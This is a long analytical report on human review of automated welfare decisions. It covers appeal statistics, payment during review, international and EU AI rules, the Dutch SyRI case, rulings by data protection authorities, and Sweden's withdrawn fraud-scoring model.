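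Visiting households after a mass cancellation is slow. At half an hour each, 1.9 million visits would take 950,000 hours, or more than 600 years of full-time work. Visits before cancellation would take just as long, but families would keep receiving food in the meantime. The state could also have stopped after the first thousand visits if those had shown the matches were unreliable.

### Why appeals understate error

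Bee's case became known because she went to court. Most people who are wrongly refused do not, so there can be far fewer successful appeals than errors.

Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 claims and 2,000 of the refusals are wrong. If a tenth of the wrongly refused claimants appeal and half of them win, the agency corrects 100 decisions. It could report that appeals overturned only 1% of its refusals, although 20% were wrong and 1,900 of those errors remain.

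In a South African survey by Howson and colleagues, 84% of respondents who had applied under the current rules had appealed at least once, but only 5.3% had ever won. The overall share of applicants who appeal may be lower, because the survey overrepresented young and educated people. Those less likely to appeal included men, people without reliable internet access, people without tertiary education and people who found the application process difficult. One interviewee had not appealed because others had said it "doesn't change anything".

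Appeals also miss people who never applied. A quarter of the respondents who had never received the grant had not applied for it, and in an average month 70% of these non-applicants were eligible. Some thought they did not qualify, and others had no device to apply with.

A count of appeals can mislead without the number of refusals. According to a parliamentary reply published by the People's Assembly, South Africa's tribunal had received 2,591 appeals about various grants by 30 September 2022. That figure alone could mean that the agency made few mistakes or that few people knew how to object. Agencies should publish refusals, appeals and successful appeals together, and re-examine a random sample of uncontested refusals.

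### Protecting income during a review

An agency can reduce the harm of a wrong decision by continuing to pay during the review, giving notice before it suspends a payment, or making a smaller hardship payment. All three mean paying some people who turn out not to be entitled.

Suppose an agency doubts the claims of 1,000 people who each receive €800 a month. As in the earlier example of flagged claims, 30% of the doubts are justified, so 300 people are not entitled and 700 are. A review takes two months of 30 days each.

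| Arrangement | Paid to people not entitled | Withheld from people entitled |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate suspension | €0 | €1,120,000 |
| Suspension after 14 days' notice | €112,000 | €429,000 |
| Hardship payment at half the usual rate | €240,000 | €560,000 |
| Full payment until the review ends | €480,000 | €0 |
| Full payment, with the review finished in 14 days | €112,000 | €0 |

The second row assumes that half of the entitled claimants clear up the problem before the notice period ends. If nobody reads the notice, the agency withholds about €859,000. Claimants who win their reviews eventually get their money back, and the agency may recover some of what it overpaid.

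The comparison between the last two rows matters most for an agency worried about cost. Faster reviews cut overpayments by more than three-quarters without withholding money from anyone entitled to it. Continued payment also gives the agency a reason to review cases quickly, because it bears the cost of its backlog, whereas claimants bear that cost under immediate suspension.

Continued payment becomes harder to defend if the agency's flags are usually right. If 90% of them were justified, full payment over two months would cost €1.44 million in overpayments to protect €160,000 for people who were entitled to it. A hardship payment might then be the better compromise. But an agency should not assume that 90% of its flags are justified until it has measured how many are.

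Some people might also appeal only to keep the payments coming. An agency can limit this by continuing payment for the first review but not for every later appeal. If it demands all the money back from claimants who lose, cautious people may give up a good case for fear of debt. Writing off these payments unless the claimant was dishonest would avoid this, but the agency would have to count the full overpayment as a cost.

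None of this helps new applicants, who have no payment to continue. They need a provisional or hardship payment, and the test for it should not depend on the disputed data. If SASSA refused an applicant because of a relative's deposit, that applicant would also fail a hardship test that used the same bank check. The agency could instead accept a signed declaration for the first month and check it later. South Africa's regulations already listed a declaration as one way to show insufficient means.

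### Reopening similar cases

When an appeal reveals an error that may affect other people, the agency should look for those people without waiting for them to appeal. Robodebt continued because nobody did this after the tribunal rulings against it. In India, the Supreme Court's order for field checks covered all the cancelled cards, including those of people who had never complained.

Appeals officers need to record the cause of each error in a form that others can search. If an officer writes "car belongs to another man with a similar name" instead of just "appeal allowed", the agency can look for other households that lost a card because of a car registered under a slightly different name.

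Sometimes the data will not show who else was affected. A bank record does not show whether a deposit was a loan, so SASSA could not identify everyone it had refused because of a loan. But it could find the people it had refused over a single unusual deposit and ask them about it. SASSA would have to process the replies and would wrongly pay some people who gave false answers. It would also owe arrears to the rest, but it should have paid them that money already.

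The usual deadline for appeals should not apply when the same error affects many people. One person's appeal can take three months to decide, and by the time the agency has traced the error to its cause, most of the other people affected will have missed a 90-day limit.

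## Who enforces the requirement

No international body can fine a government for ignoring UNESCO's call for a "final human determination", and a claimant will rarely win a case on that call alone. Enforcement depends on a treaty, statute or constitutional right that contains a similar requirement and lets someone act on it.

### What UNESCO can ask for

UNESCO's recommendations are not binding, but its constitution obliges member states to report on what they have done about them, normally every four years. When states adopted the recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's Director-General, said the organisation would ask them "to report regularly on their progress and practices", in a statement reproduced in Beijing Normal University's *教科文组织会员国通过首份人工智能伦理全球协议*.

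Each government writes its own report, which can describe a national AI strategy and an ethics committee without mentioning the benefits office. UNESCO has no inspectors to check. Under the recommendation, states should monitor their policies "credibly and transparently", but according to their own conditions and constitutional arrangements, so UNESCO leaves most of the checking to the governments themselves.

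It also offers two tools, which UNESCO launched in Prague on 13 December 2022. The Readiness Assessment Methodology covers a whole country, including its laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure, while the Ethical Impact Assessment covers a single system, ideally before an agency buys it. This second tool is far more useful to a benefits agency because it can establish who will review a refusal and what that person will see, whereas a national assessment may show only that the country has a data protection law.

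UNESCO had worked with nearly 60 countries on readiness assessments by 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. UNESCO reports that in 2024 it helped 60 member states, almost a third of its members, build the recommendation's principles into laws and policies. These figures count countries that received help, which may not have finished an assessment or changed a law.

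More countries have followed. India launched its assessment at an AI summit in New Delhi, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact* (2026). El Salvador's assessment mentions AI already at work in public services, Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* reports. An assessor would also need refusal rates and case files to find out whether anyone reviews the AI's decisions properly.

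The United States will have no duty to report to UNESCO once it leaves the organization. It announced its withdrawal in July 2025. Brookings' *What the US loses by exiting UNESCO* (2025) gives the departure date as 31 December 2026, and UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025) also puts it at the end of December. American claimants lose little in practice, since the recommendation never gave them a right they could enforce. The United States was not a member when other countries adopted the recommendation, having left in 2018 and rejoined in 2023.

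The Council of Europe's 2021 declaration on welfare has even weaker follow-up. It sets no reporting cycle, and the ministers' power to ask governments what they have done applies to recommendations, not declarations, so a government that has done nothing about it does not have to explain why. So far the declaration has mainly influenced later guidance, such as the 2026 handbook's advice on social services.

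### A treaty waiting for ratifications

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI would bind states only after they ratify it; signing shows an intention to join. The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

By 23 October 2026 only the European Union had ratified the treaty, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Some websites wrongly report that it took effect in November 2025. According to *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* on Kris Yotam's wiki, five parties must ratify, including three member states of the Council of Europe, and the treaty then takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member state. Even if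 the four remaining ratifications had arrived on 5 December 2026, the treaty could not have taken effect before 1 April 2027.

Once in force, the treaty will require "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" for people whose human rights an AI system significantly affects. Its explanatory report gives human review before or after the decision as an example, so a state could comply by letting software stop a benefit and offering a review later. The treaty also covers only AI systems.

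Governments that join the treaty will report to a conference of the parties, with the first report due within two years of joining. Claimants will have no international court or committee to complain to, so they will have to use whatever remedies their own state provides.

The Council of Europe's AI committee adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing AI systems, in November 2024. Parties can choose whether to use it. An agency first analyses where and how it will use the system, to decide whether a fuller assessment is necessary. It consults the people affected, then rates the possible harms by severity, number of people harmed, reversibility and likelihood. It then plans how to prevent or reduce those harms, and repeats the process as the system changes.

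In a HUDERIA consultation on software that suspends housing support, an agency might learn that many tenants do not open official letters. It would then have to rate eviction as a likely and hard-to-reverse harm, and could respond by continuing payment until an official had spoken to the tenant. HUDERIA is a good way to reach that decision, but it gives outsiders no power to object if the agency rates eviction as unlikely and proceeds.

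### Complaints by unions and charities

The European Social Charter, an older treaty, protects the rights to social security and social assistance. Grega Strban discusses the Charter and the body that supervises it, the European Committee of Social Rights, in a chapter of *The Right to Social Security* (2025). In the 16 states that have accepted the Charter's collective complaints procedure, trade unions, employers' organisations and certain international non-governmental organisations can complain to the committee about these rights. The Netherlands, France and Sweden have accepted the procedure, but Germany and the United Kingdom have not.

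A complaint concerns a law or practice, so the organisation does not need to find a claimant who has suffered from it or go through the national courts first. This suits automated welfare because someone wrongly refused benefits may not know that software was involved, while a union could use the scheme's regulations and published statistics to challenge it as a whole.

The committee has long understood the right to social assistance to include an appeal to an independent body. A union could argue that an appeal that reruns the same database check, as in the South African grant case, does not meet that standard. The union would not have to prove that the system counts as AI.

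The European Committee of Social Rights can find that a state has breached the European Social Charter, and can ask for immediate measures in urgent cases. It can't cancel a suspension, award arrears to a claimant or order an agency to switch off its software. The Committee of Ministers, made up of the member states' governments, follows up on the findings and may recommend changes. A finding mostly helps people already pressing to change national law.

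### The AI Act

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI. Point 5(a) covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It addresses debts more clearly than the Council of Europe's declaration does, since "reclaim" plainly includes recovering overpayments.

It is less certain whether point 5(a) covers fraud scores. An agency might argue that its model only selects claims for staff to check and does not evaluate anyone's eligibility. This argument is weak if a high score leads directly to a suspension, but stronger if it leads to a routine check while payment continues. The act also exempts some listed systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people. Fraud scoring usually involves profiling, so this exemption will rarely help an agency whose score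 falls within point 5(a).

#### What the four articles require

Article 14 requires the company or agency that develops a high-risk system to build it so that people can oversee it effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a weak safeguard, because the experiments with discriminatory advice showed that people can receive a warning and still follow the advice. The act requires two people to verify a result only for certain biometric identification systems, so one reviewer is enough for benefits decisions.

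Article 26 requires the agency using the system to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. The agency must also tell claimants that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them, and keep any system logs it controls for at least six months.

Under Article 27, a public agency must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must describe who might be harmed, how human oversight will work and what the agency will do if that harm occurs, including how people can complain. The agency must report the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI products.

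Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The agency must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The explanation is useful for an appeal, but Article 86 does not give people a right to have an official decide the case again.

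Officers at the imaginary agency have one minute to confirm each suspension. If their screen includes a button to reject the flag, the software may satisfy Article 14. The agency is more vulnerable under Article 26, because a regulator could hold that an officer with one minute lacks the "necessary support". But the act sets no minimum time and no maximum rate of wrong decisions, and the agency's lawyers would cite the training certificates and the reject button in its defense.

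#### A delay of sixteen months

These duties were due to apply to welfare systems from 2 August 2026. The EU published amendments on 24 July, and they took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules for Annex III systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the text of the act.

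The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late technical standards and unprepared national authorities as reasons for the delay, because they had made compliance more burdensome than expected. That is a fair reason to delay some of the rules for developers. It is a less convincing reason to delay a benefits agency's duty to give its reviewers training and authority, which the agency could meet without a technical standard.

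Systems already in use may have longer to comply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the amendments clarify which of them receive a grace period. The original act exempted existing high-risk systems unless their design changed significantly, but set a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for those intended for public authorities. On that timetable, an agency that introduced a system shortly before December 2027 might have well over two years before the rules applied to it.

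Two other amendments affect reviewers. One replaces organisations' duty to ensure that staff have sufficient "AI literacy" with a weaker duty to take measures to support its development. The separate training requirement in Article 26 will still cover the people who oversee high-risk systems. The other lets agencies that use high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An agency could then test whether its reviewers clear false flags equally often for different groups, which the DWP in Britain could not do for most protected characteristics. The agency would still need the data, which claimants may not want to provide.

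Anyone who thinks an organisation has broken the act will be able to complain to the market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the complainant has no right to a ruling on their own benefit. The authority can require corrections or take a system out of use. The act sets fines of up to €15 million for breaches of Article 26 but lets each country decide how far they apply to public bodies, so in some countries a welfare agency could be exempt from a fine that a private lender would have to pay.

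### The SyRI case

Dutch campaigners stopped a welfare fraud system without any of this AI legislation. The system included a human check, and a UN expert on poverty took part in the case.

SyRI had a legal basis from 2014, though similar projects began earlier. Public bodies such as municipalities, the tax administration and the benefits agencies could ask the minister for social affairs to run it for a joint project. The law let them combine 17 categories of data, including work, housing, debts, education and past sanctions. The Hague District Court (2020) found it hard to imagine any personal data that the categories would not cover.

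A foundation first replaced names and addresses with codes and ran the combined files through a risk model. Each indicator was worth points, with rarer indicators worth more, and a total above a set threshold counted as a potential hit. One of the State's examples was a person who received social assistance as a single householder but a healthcare allowance as part of a married couple. The foundation then restored the identities behind the hits and passed them to the labour inspectorate, where analysts removed false positives and decided who was worth investigating. The minister sent the participating bodies a risk report on each of those people.

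A risk report could stay on a register for up to two years, and nobody told the person it concerned unless an investigation followed or the person asked. Some municipalities sent letters to tell residents that a project covered their neighbourhood, but elsewhere residents had to rely on a notice in the government gazette. The State confirmed at the hearing that it had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts.

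#### Who sued, and what the UN expert added

Four civil rights and privacy organisations, a national council of benefit clients and two writers served the summons on 27 March 2018. FNV, the largest Dutch trade union federation, joined them later. The court declared the client council's and the writers' claims inadmissible, so the case went ahead only on the other organisations' claims. Someone who did not know that a risk report existed would have struggled to bring the case alone.

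Philip Alston, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty, sent the court a written submission, although he was not a party to the case. He warned that SyRI posed "significant potential threats to human rights, in particular for the poorest in society" (quoted in American Society of International Law, 2020). New York University's Digital Welfare State and Human Rights Project helped prepare the submission. The project's director attended the hearing on 29 October 2019 and described it in *Profiling the Poor in the Dutch Welfare State* (Center for Human Rights and Global Justice, 2019).

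The judgment mentions Alston's support for one argument, that SyRI had a discriminatory and stigmatising effect. The claimants said that looking harder for fraud in poor neighbourhoods would uncover more of it, which would then seem to justify targeting those neighbourhoods. The judges accepted that SyRI could inadvertently make connections based on low socio-economic status or an immigration background, but did not find that it had done so.

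As a UN expert, Alston could draw attention to who was bearing the risk, and his submission may have influenced the judges. But the claimants still needed a law that the court could apply, and the judges based their decision on the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a binding treaty.

#### What the judges decided about the human check

The claimants argued that a risk report was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, because removing false positives did not amount to meaningful human intervention. The State denied this and said the exceptions would apply in any case. The judges left the question open because they could decide the case under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. But they found that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life, even if no investigation or penalty followed.

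The judges considered the human check when they asked whether the law contained enough safeguards against discrimination, and held that the check was insufficient. The public could not find out how the analysts made the final selection, and the people concerned were not told. The data protection authority had only a general supervisory role afterwards. Neither the judges nor the residents could tell whether the analysts had worked carefully.

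The State called the model a simple decision tree but refused to disclose its indicators, in case people changed their behaviour to avoid detection. The judges said they therefore could not verify this description. They also criticised the lack of independent review before each project, since the advisory group that examined requests included bodies with an interest in catching fraud.

On 5 February 2020, just over 22 months after the summons, the court declared that the provisions governing SyRI had no binding effect because they breached Article 8. The formal order was narrower than the order to stop using SyRI that ASIL describes, but the government could hardly continue without those provisions, and it did not appeal. The judges refused to order the State to reveal the risk models from two projects or destroy the data. They also accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that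 governments should use new technology for it. A fraud system with published indicators and independent oversight might have survived.

The New York project's director predicted in OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* that the decision would "resonate far beyond Dutch borders". But the court awarded the claimants €3,250.51 in costs, so organisations bringing similar cases would have to fund most of two years of litigation themselves.

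### Data protection authorities

A claimant can complain to a data protection authority for free and without a lawyer. The authority can also start an investigation itself. Under the GDPR, it can demand information, order an agency to change how it uses data, or ban the processing. It can fine companies, but each country decides whether its authority can also fine public bodies.

Italy's data protection authority fined INPS, the national social security institute, €300,000 in 2021. INPS had searched for politicians among claimants of a pandemic payment before deciding whether holding office disqualified them. A reviewer could not have corrected this by checking the files more closely, because INPS had not yet decided what made a claim wrong.

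In 2022 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the tax administration €3.7 million over a blacklist of people it suspected of fraud, in addition to an earlier fine over childcare benefits. The list covered about 270,000 people, many of whom did not know they were on it.

In November 2024 the same authority concluded that DUO, the agency that pays student grants, had discriminated unlawfully in its fraud checks. Students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant. DUO had used an algorithm to score these students by age, type of education and distance from the parental home, and used the scores to help choose whom to investigate. Vocational students received higher risk scores than university students, but DUO could not justify treating them as a greater risk. DUO had already stopped using the algorithm when the authority reached its conclusion.

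These decisions concerned the choice of data and criteria. They did not measure how well officials handled the cases that reached them. One reason is that an unlawful criterion is easier to prove than poor review. An investigator can read the criterion in the model's documentation, but to measure officials' accuracy they would have to find out which claimants were honest.

The authority's 2025 demand that the tax administration test its selection tools came closer, because it covered whether human involvement was meaningful. But the tax administration runs the tests itself, so the result will depend on what it chooses to measure.

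This route can become slow after an agency appeals. In Austria, five years passed between the ban on the employment service's scoring of jobseekers and the lower court's ruling in the service's favour. The court relied on the advisers' authority and did not require evidence of how often they had corrected a wrong score. There was little such evidence to collect, because the service had never put the tool into full operation.

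### Choosing a route

| Route | Who can start it | How long it takes | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO reporting | UNESCO asks, governments reply | Normally a four-year cycle | Nothing |
| Framework Convention | Nobody yet | Not in force | Reports between governments, once in force |
| European Social Charter | Unions, employers and certain organisations | Often years | Nothing directly, but it can find a breach |
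| AI Act | Anyone can complain, and the regulator can act alone | New welfare systems from December 2027 | Corrections, withdrawal and sometimes fines |
| Data protection authority | A person affected, or the authority itself | Months to years, longer with appeals | Changes, a ban and sometimes fines |
| National court | People affected and, in some countries, organisations | 22 months for SyRI | Set aside a decision or a law |

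Most of these routes are too slow to help someone who has just lost their rent money. That person needs an ordinary appeal and, where national law allows it, an urgent court order to keep the payment going. The other routes are better suited to changing the scheme. A complaint to the data protection authority is usually the cheapest first step, because the authority can obtain documents that claimants can't. An organisation can then use the authority's findings in court.

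The most successful cases have been about whether a review existed, whether the reviewer had authority, or whether outsiders could see how it worked. None of the decisions described here included a measure of whether reviewers caught errors. Even the test in the EU court's SCHUFA ruling is only how strongly the decision depends on a score, and an agency might try to meet it by citing how often reviewers override the score.

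Many courts and regulators already have the powers to test the quality of human review. They could order an agency to hand over a random sample of reviewed cases and appoint independent officials to decide them again. For SyRI, the analysts' records might have shown how many of the model's hits they removed and how many of the remaining people had done nothing wrong.

Enforcement depends partly on which side has the burden of proof. In an ordinary appeal, a claimant generally tries to show that one decision was wrong, without access to anyone else's file. In the SyRI case, the State had to justify an interference with private life, so its refusal to provide evidence counted against it. Organisations that doubt the quality of human review should look for a claim that requires the State to justify itself in this way, and ask the agency early for its error rates. An agency that relies on its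 reviewers as a safeguard but has never checked their work would then have to explain why a court should trust them.

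## What to do when human review is not enough

An agency that tests its reviewers may find that they miss most false flags, or that they introduce as many errors as they correct. Better review conditions can help. In some experiments, people did better when they recorded their own decision before seeing the software's. But the careful team in the earlier example would have had to clear nearly every false flag to meet the agency's limit on wrong suspensions. If reviewers can't realistically improve enough to meet such a limit, the agency has to change the system or use it for something else.

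UNESCO and the Council of Europe accept that some AI systems should not run, even with a human reviewer. Scholars disagree about what should replace the reviewer as the main safeguard.

### Oversight as an excuse

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) makes a general case against relying on reviewers. Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents on such oversight. Most of the research suggested that people could not do what these policies expected. Green argues that the policies also do harm, because officials and the public accept a flawed system more readily when a person is supposed to check it.

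Green's examples include a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on a score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The court allowed judges to consider the score if they kept their discretion, and it upheld the sentence in this case because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is useless if it is not allowed to change a sentence, and that if it does change sentences, the court should have asked whether it was good enough for that.

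Austria's employment service praised its jobseeker scores as objective and precise, but when critics raised concerns, it called them only a "second opinion" for the adviser.

Reviewing individual cases, however accurately, does not change whom a system targets. Even if SyRI's analysts had caught every false positive, the Dutch state would still have searched for fraud only in what it called problem districts, and the analysts' accuracy would have made that choice harder to challenge.

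Green would make the agency justify the system before using it. The agency would publish a report on whether to use software for the decision, based on how much discretion the decision needs and how reliable the software has proved in tests. Reliable software could apply a fixed rule largely by itself. If the software is unreliable and the decision needs discretion, officials would decide without it. If only one of those conditions holds, they would also decide alone, unless research shows that the software improves their decisions.

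An agency that plans to rely on human reviewers would also have to show that they can review decisions effectively. Green suggests testing this in laboratory experiments, first with members of the public and then with practitioners, and monitoring the reviews after launch. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar rule for surveillance technology, which city departments may not use until the council has discussed their report in public and approved it.

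This plan's weak point is its reliance on laboratory tests. They could not have shown the benefit of Colorado's child protection score, because that benefit appeared in later hospital records. Tests can also make a system look better than it is, as the trial with unemployment adjudicators probably did. A council could instead approve a limited live trial with a comparison group, and let the agency continue using the system only if the results are good.

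Approval also depends on what the agency discloses. The Robodebt proposal left out its legal problem, but outside lawyers might have spotted it if the government had published the proposal. Claimants would still need an official who can restore their rent money, because even a well-informed council can't do that in individual cases. Green does not propose letting algorithms run without human oversight.

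### Who takes the blame

When a system fails, its reviewer is an easy person to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, then at the Data & Society Research Institute, called this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the person nearest an automated system may absorb the blame for its failure, "accidentally or intentionally", in the words of EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) analyses well-known accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage of them. An Observer column, *Moral crumple zones*, applies the idea to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France plane and the safety driver in an Uber car.

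Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a faulty facial recognition match. The companies behind the software blamed the officers who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

A benefits reviewer could easily end up in the same position. Suppose an officer has 27 minutes for a review that takes 90, and confirms a suspension that leads to an eviction. The file lists the officer's name but not those of the managers who set the caseload and bought the software. Requiring a named officer to decide makes this more likely, though it also gives the claimant someone to contact.

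Elish's argument does not excuse every reviewer. An officer who had time to call the employer and chose not to has failed the claimant. Senior people are sometimes blamed too, as when the Dutch government resigned after the childcare benefits scandal. Unlike the harm from a plane crash, welfare errors are scattered across thousands of households, so there may be no public search for a culprit. In that case, the reviewer may reassure people that the system is safe more than absorb blame for it.

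An agency can divide responsibility according to what each person controls. Reviewers should answer for how carefully they check each case. The head of the agency should sign a public statement giving the number of reviewers, the time they have for each case and the error rate the agency accepts. The head is then responsible if reviewers miss errors at the rate the agency's tests predicted.

### A right to an accurate decision

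Aziz Huq, an American legal scholar, starts from the claimant's interest in a correct result and proposes an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision instead of a right to a human one. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he examined the possible moral grounds for a right to a human decision, including accuracy and people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, and found each inadequate. His "well-calibrated" standard covers due process and privacy as well as statistical accuracy, according to Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation.

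The argument against a right to an official's decision is serious in welfare because officials make many mistakes. If software decided a type of claim correctly 95% of the time and officials were right 80% of the time, such a right would leave more claimants with the wrong result.

Huq also doubts that individual appeals always reduce errors. In an essay for Psyche, he imagines wealthy parents who object to low grades their children deserved and persuade fallible officials to raise them. The same could happen with benefits. In the earlier example, appeals corrected 100 of 2,000 wrong refusals. If 1,500 people the agency had rightly refused also appealed, and 150 of them won, wrong decisions would rise from 2,000 to 2,050. Huq concludes that a review should also examine how the tool performs overall and whether it can improve.

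But the two kinds of error are not equally harmful. Those appeals would have restored the income of 100 people who were entitled to it and paid 150 who were not. Most claimants would probably accept that trade-off, and a government reasonably could too.

Statistical calibration also protects groups better than individuals. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives each of 1,000 claimants a 70% chance of having been overpaid, and 700 of them were. If the agency stops all 1,000 payments, 300 people lose money they were entitled to, and none of them can show that the model malfunctioned. An official working from the same data might do no better, but can also call employers to find out which claimants were overpaid.

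Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to make, and that automation favours facts that are easy to count. These concerns apply more to deciding whether someone should get a hardship payment than to checking whether they have reached pension age. They also say that people often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output, so their argument supports letting officials make decisions like the first from the start rather than having them check a machine's answer.

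A claimant needs both a system that is accurate overall and a person who can look into the facts of the case. The right Huq proposes provides overall accuracy more directly than most human-review rules do, but it is a poor substitute for a person looking into the case whenever the decisive fact is missing from the data.

### Sweden withdraws a fraud model

The Swedish social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, used a machine-learning model to check parents who claimed a benefit for staying home with a sick child. The agency introduced the model in 2013, and a high enough score automatically triggered an investigation, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*.

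An investigation by Lighthouse Reports (2024) and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found that an official inspectorate had concluded as early as 2018 that the model did not treat applicants equally, and that the agency's own data protection officer had questioned the model's legality in 2020. The agency rejected the inspectorate's conclusions.

The journalists obtained the inspectorate's data on 6,129 investigations from 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of the cases, and the other 1,047 were a random sample. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* sets out the results:

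| Group | Compared with | Selected by the model | Wrongly flagged, among those who made no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | Over 1.5 times as often | Over 1.7 times as often |
| Foreign background | Swedish background | Nearly 2.5 times | 2.4 times |
| No university degree | Degree | 3.3 times | Over 3 times |
| Income below the median | Income above it | 3 times | Over 3 times |

The random sample showed that women made no more mistakes than men. These are old figures, but the agency refused to release newer ones.

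The results also show why an accuracy standard needs careful wording. The model's flags were 1.2 times as likely to be correct for people with a foreign background as for people with a Swedish background. A court that looked only at the reliability of flags might have concluded that the model favoured people with a foreign background. But it flagged them so much more often that far more of those who had done nothing wrong were investigated.

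The agency did not dispute the journalists' analysis. It argued that being wrongly selected was no disadvantage, because a human investigator always made the final decision. This is the false reassurance that Green describes. Investigations delayed payments, so some parents went without money for essentials before an investigator had decided their case.

The data protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection in June 2025, and its letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, cited the Lighthouse Reports article. The agency replied on 5 September that it had stopped using the model a little over a month earlier. On 18 November IMY closed the case because the processing had stopped and the agency had no current plans to resume it. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) contains no ruling on whether the model had been lawful, so parents whom the model had wrongly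 flagged got no official finding they could use.

The agency told Computer Weekly it had taken the model out of use to assess whether the model complied with the EU's AI Act. It also said it did not plan to bring the model back because employers now supply data on absences, which it expected to be fairly accurate. The timing suggests the inspection also played a part.

The agency has not given up risk profiling. Försäkringskassan's *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete* (2026), a report to the government, describes a profile for sickness benefit that compares payments with employers' declarations. It also describes a pilot aimed at the 8% of people who, by the agency's estimate, account for 80% of deliberate wrong payments. The pilot led to more repayment demands and police reports than ordinary checks, but neither proves fraud. Lighthouse Reports found that the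 agency had earlier estimated fraud in the sick-child benefit by counting any application with two or more wrongly paid days as deliberate, without establishing intent.

A government inquiry has since proposed using data analysis more widely to select cases and keeping the methods and risk factors secret where disclosure could undermine the checks. Sweden's human rights institute (Institutet för mänskliga rättigheter) opposes this in its *Remissvar över betänkandet Ett datalyft mot fel, fusk och frånvaro (SOU 2025:108)* (2026). It cites the withdrawn model and criticises the inquiry for not learning from earlier systems.

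#### Whether to ban risk profiling

Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls for a ban on risk profiling in social security and says human review is not a sufficient safeguard. It objects mainly that profiling targets people because they resemble past offenders, not because of anything they have done, a problem that more accurate data would not solve. Amnesty also found very little published evidence that such systems work. In Rotterdam, experts judged that a welfare fraud model performed little better than random selection, even though its data included the length of a person's last relationship (Lighthouse Reports, 2023).

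Without a model, an agency still has to decide whom to check, and its staff may be biased too, as Amsterdam's were before Smart Check. Choosing cases at random avoids this bias. In the Swedish agency's random sample, 20.2% of applications contained at least one wrongly paid day, so about one check in five would find an error. The other four would inconvenience people who had done nothing wrong, but no group would be checked more than its share. A mix of random checks and checks based on a specific conflict in the records seems a better starting point than a model's risk score.

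### Replacing the model

| Option | What a mistake does to the claimant | Who can usually adopt it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules | Prompts a check for a stated reason | The agency | A bad rule affects every similar case |
| Simpler eligibility | Leaves an award slightly too high or low | Parliament | Less tailored awards |
| Automatic approvals only | May create a debt later | The agency | Slower decisions for everyone else |
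| Finding people who miss out | Sends a needless letter, or none | The agency, if the law allows the data use | Can turn into rationing |
| Withdrawal | Depends on the checks that remain | The agency, a regulator or a court | Officials' own errors return |

Sweden's employer data could support a published rule. The agency might tell a parent, "Your employer reported no absence on 4 March, but you claimed for that day." The parent can understand this and may be able to show that the employer entered the wrong date. A parent flagged by a risk score has no comparable claim to dispute.

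Agencies often say that publishing their criteria would help people evade checks. That worry is reasonable for a rule based on typical fraudsters, who could change the details that make them look suspicious, but weak for a rule based on the conditions of the benefit, because a parent who stops claiming for days at work is obeying the law. Publication does not make a rule correct, however. Robodebt's averaging rule was simple but wrong, and a published rule to check everyone under 25 would still profile people by age.

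Simpler eligibility rules remove some of the questions that software and officials get wrong. Sweden's inspectorate concluded that the way benefit rules are written, a shortage of reliable digital data and ageing IT systems limit further automation, according to the agency's response (Försäkringskassan (2026)). The trade union confederation TCO supports a proposal to drop a separate notification that parents must make for parental benefit. Removing unnecessary forms is a good place to start because no one loses anything by it.

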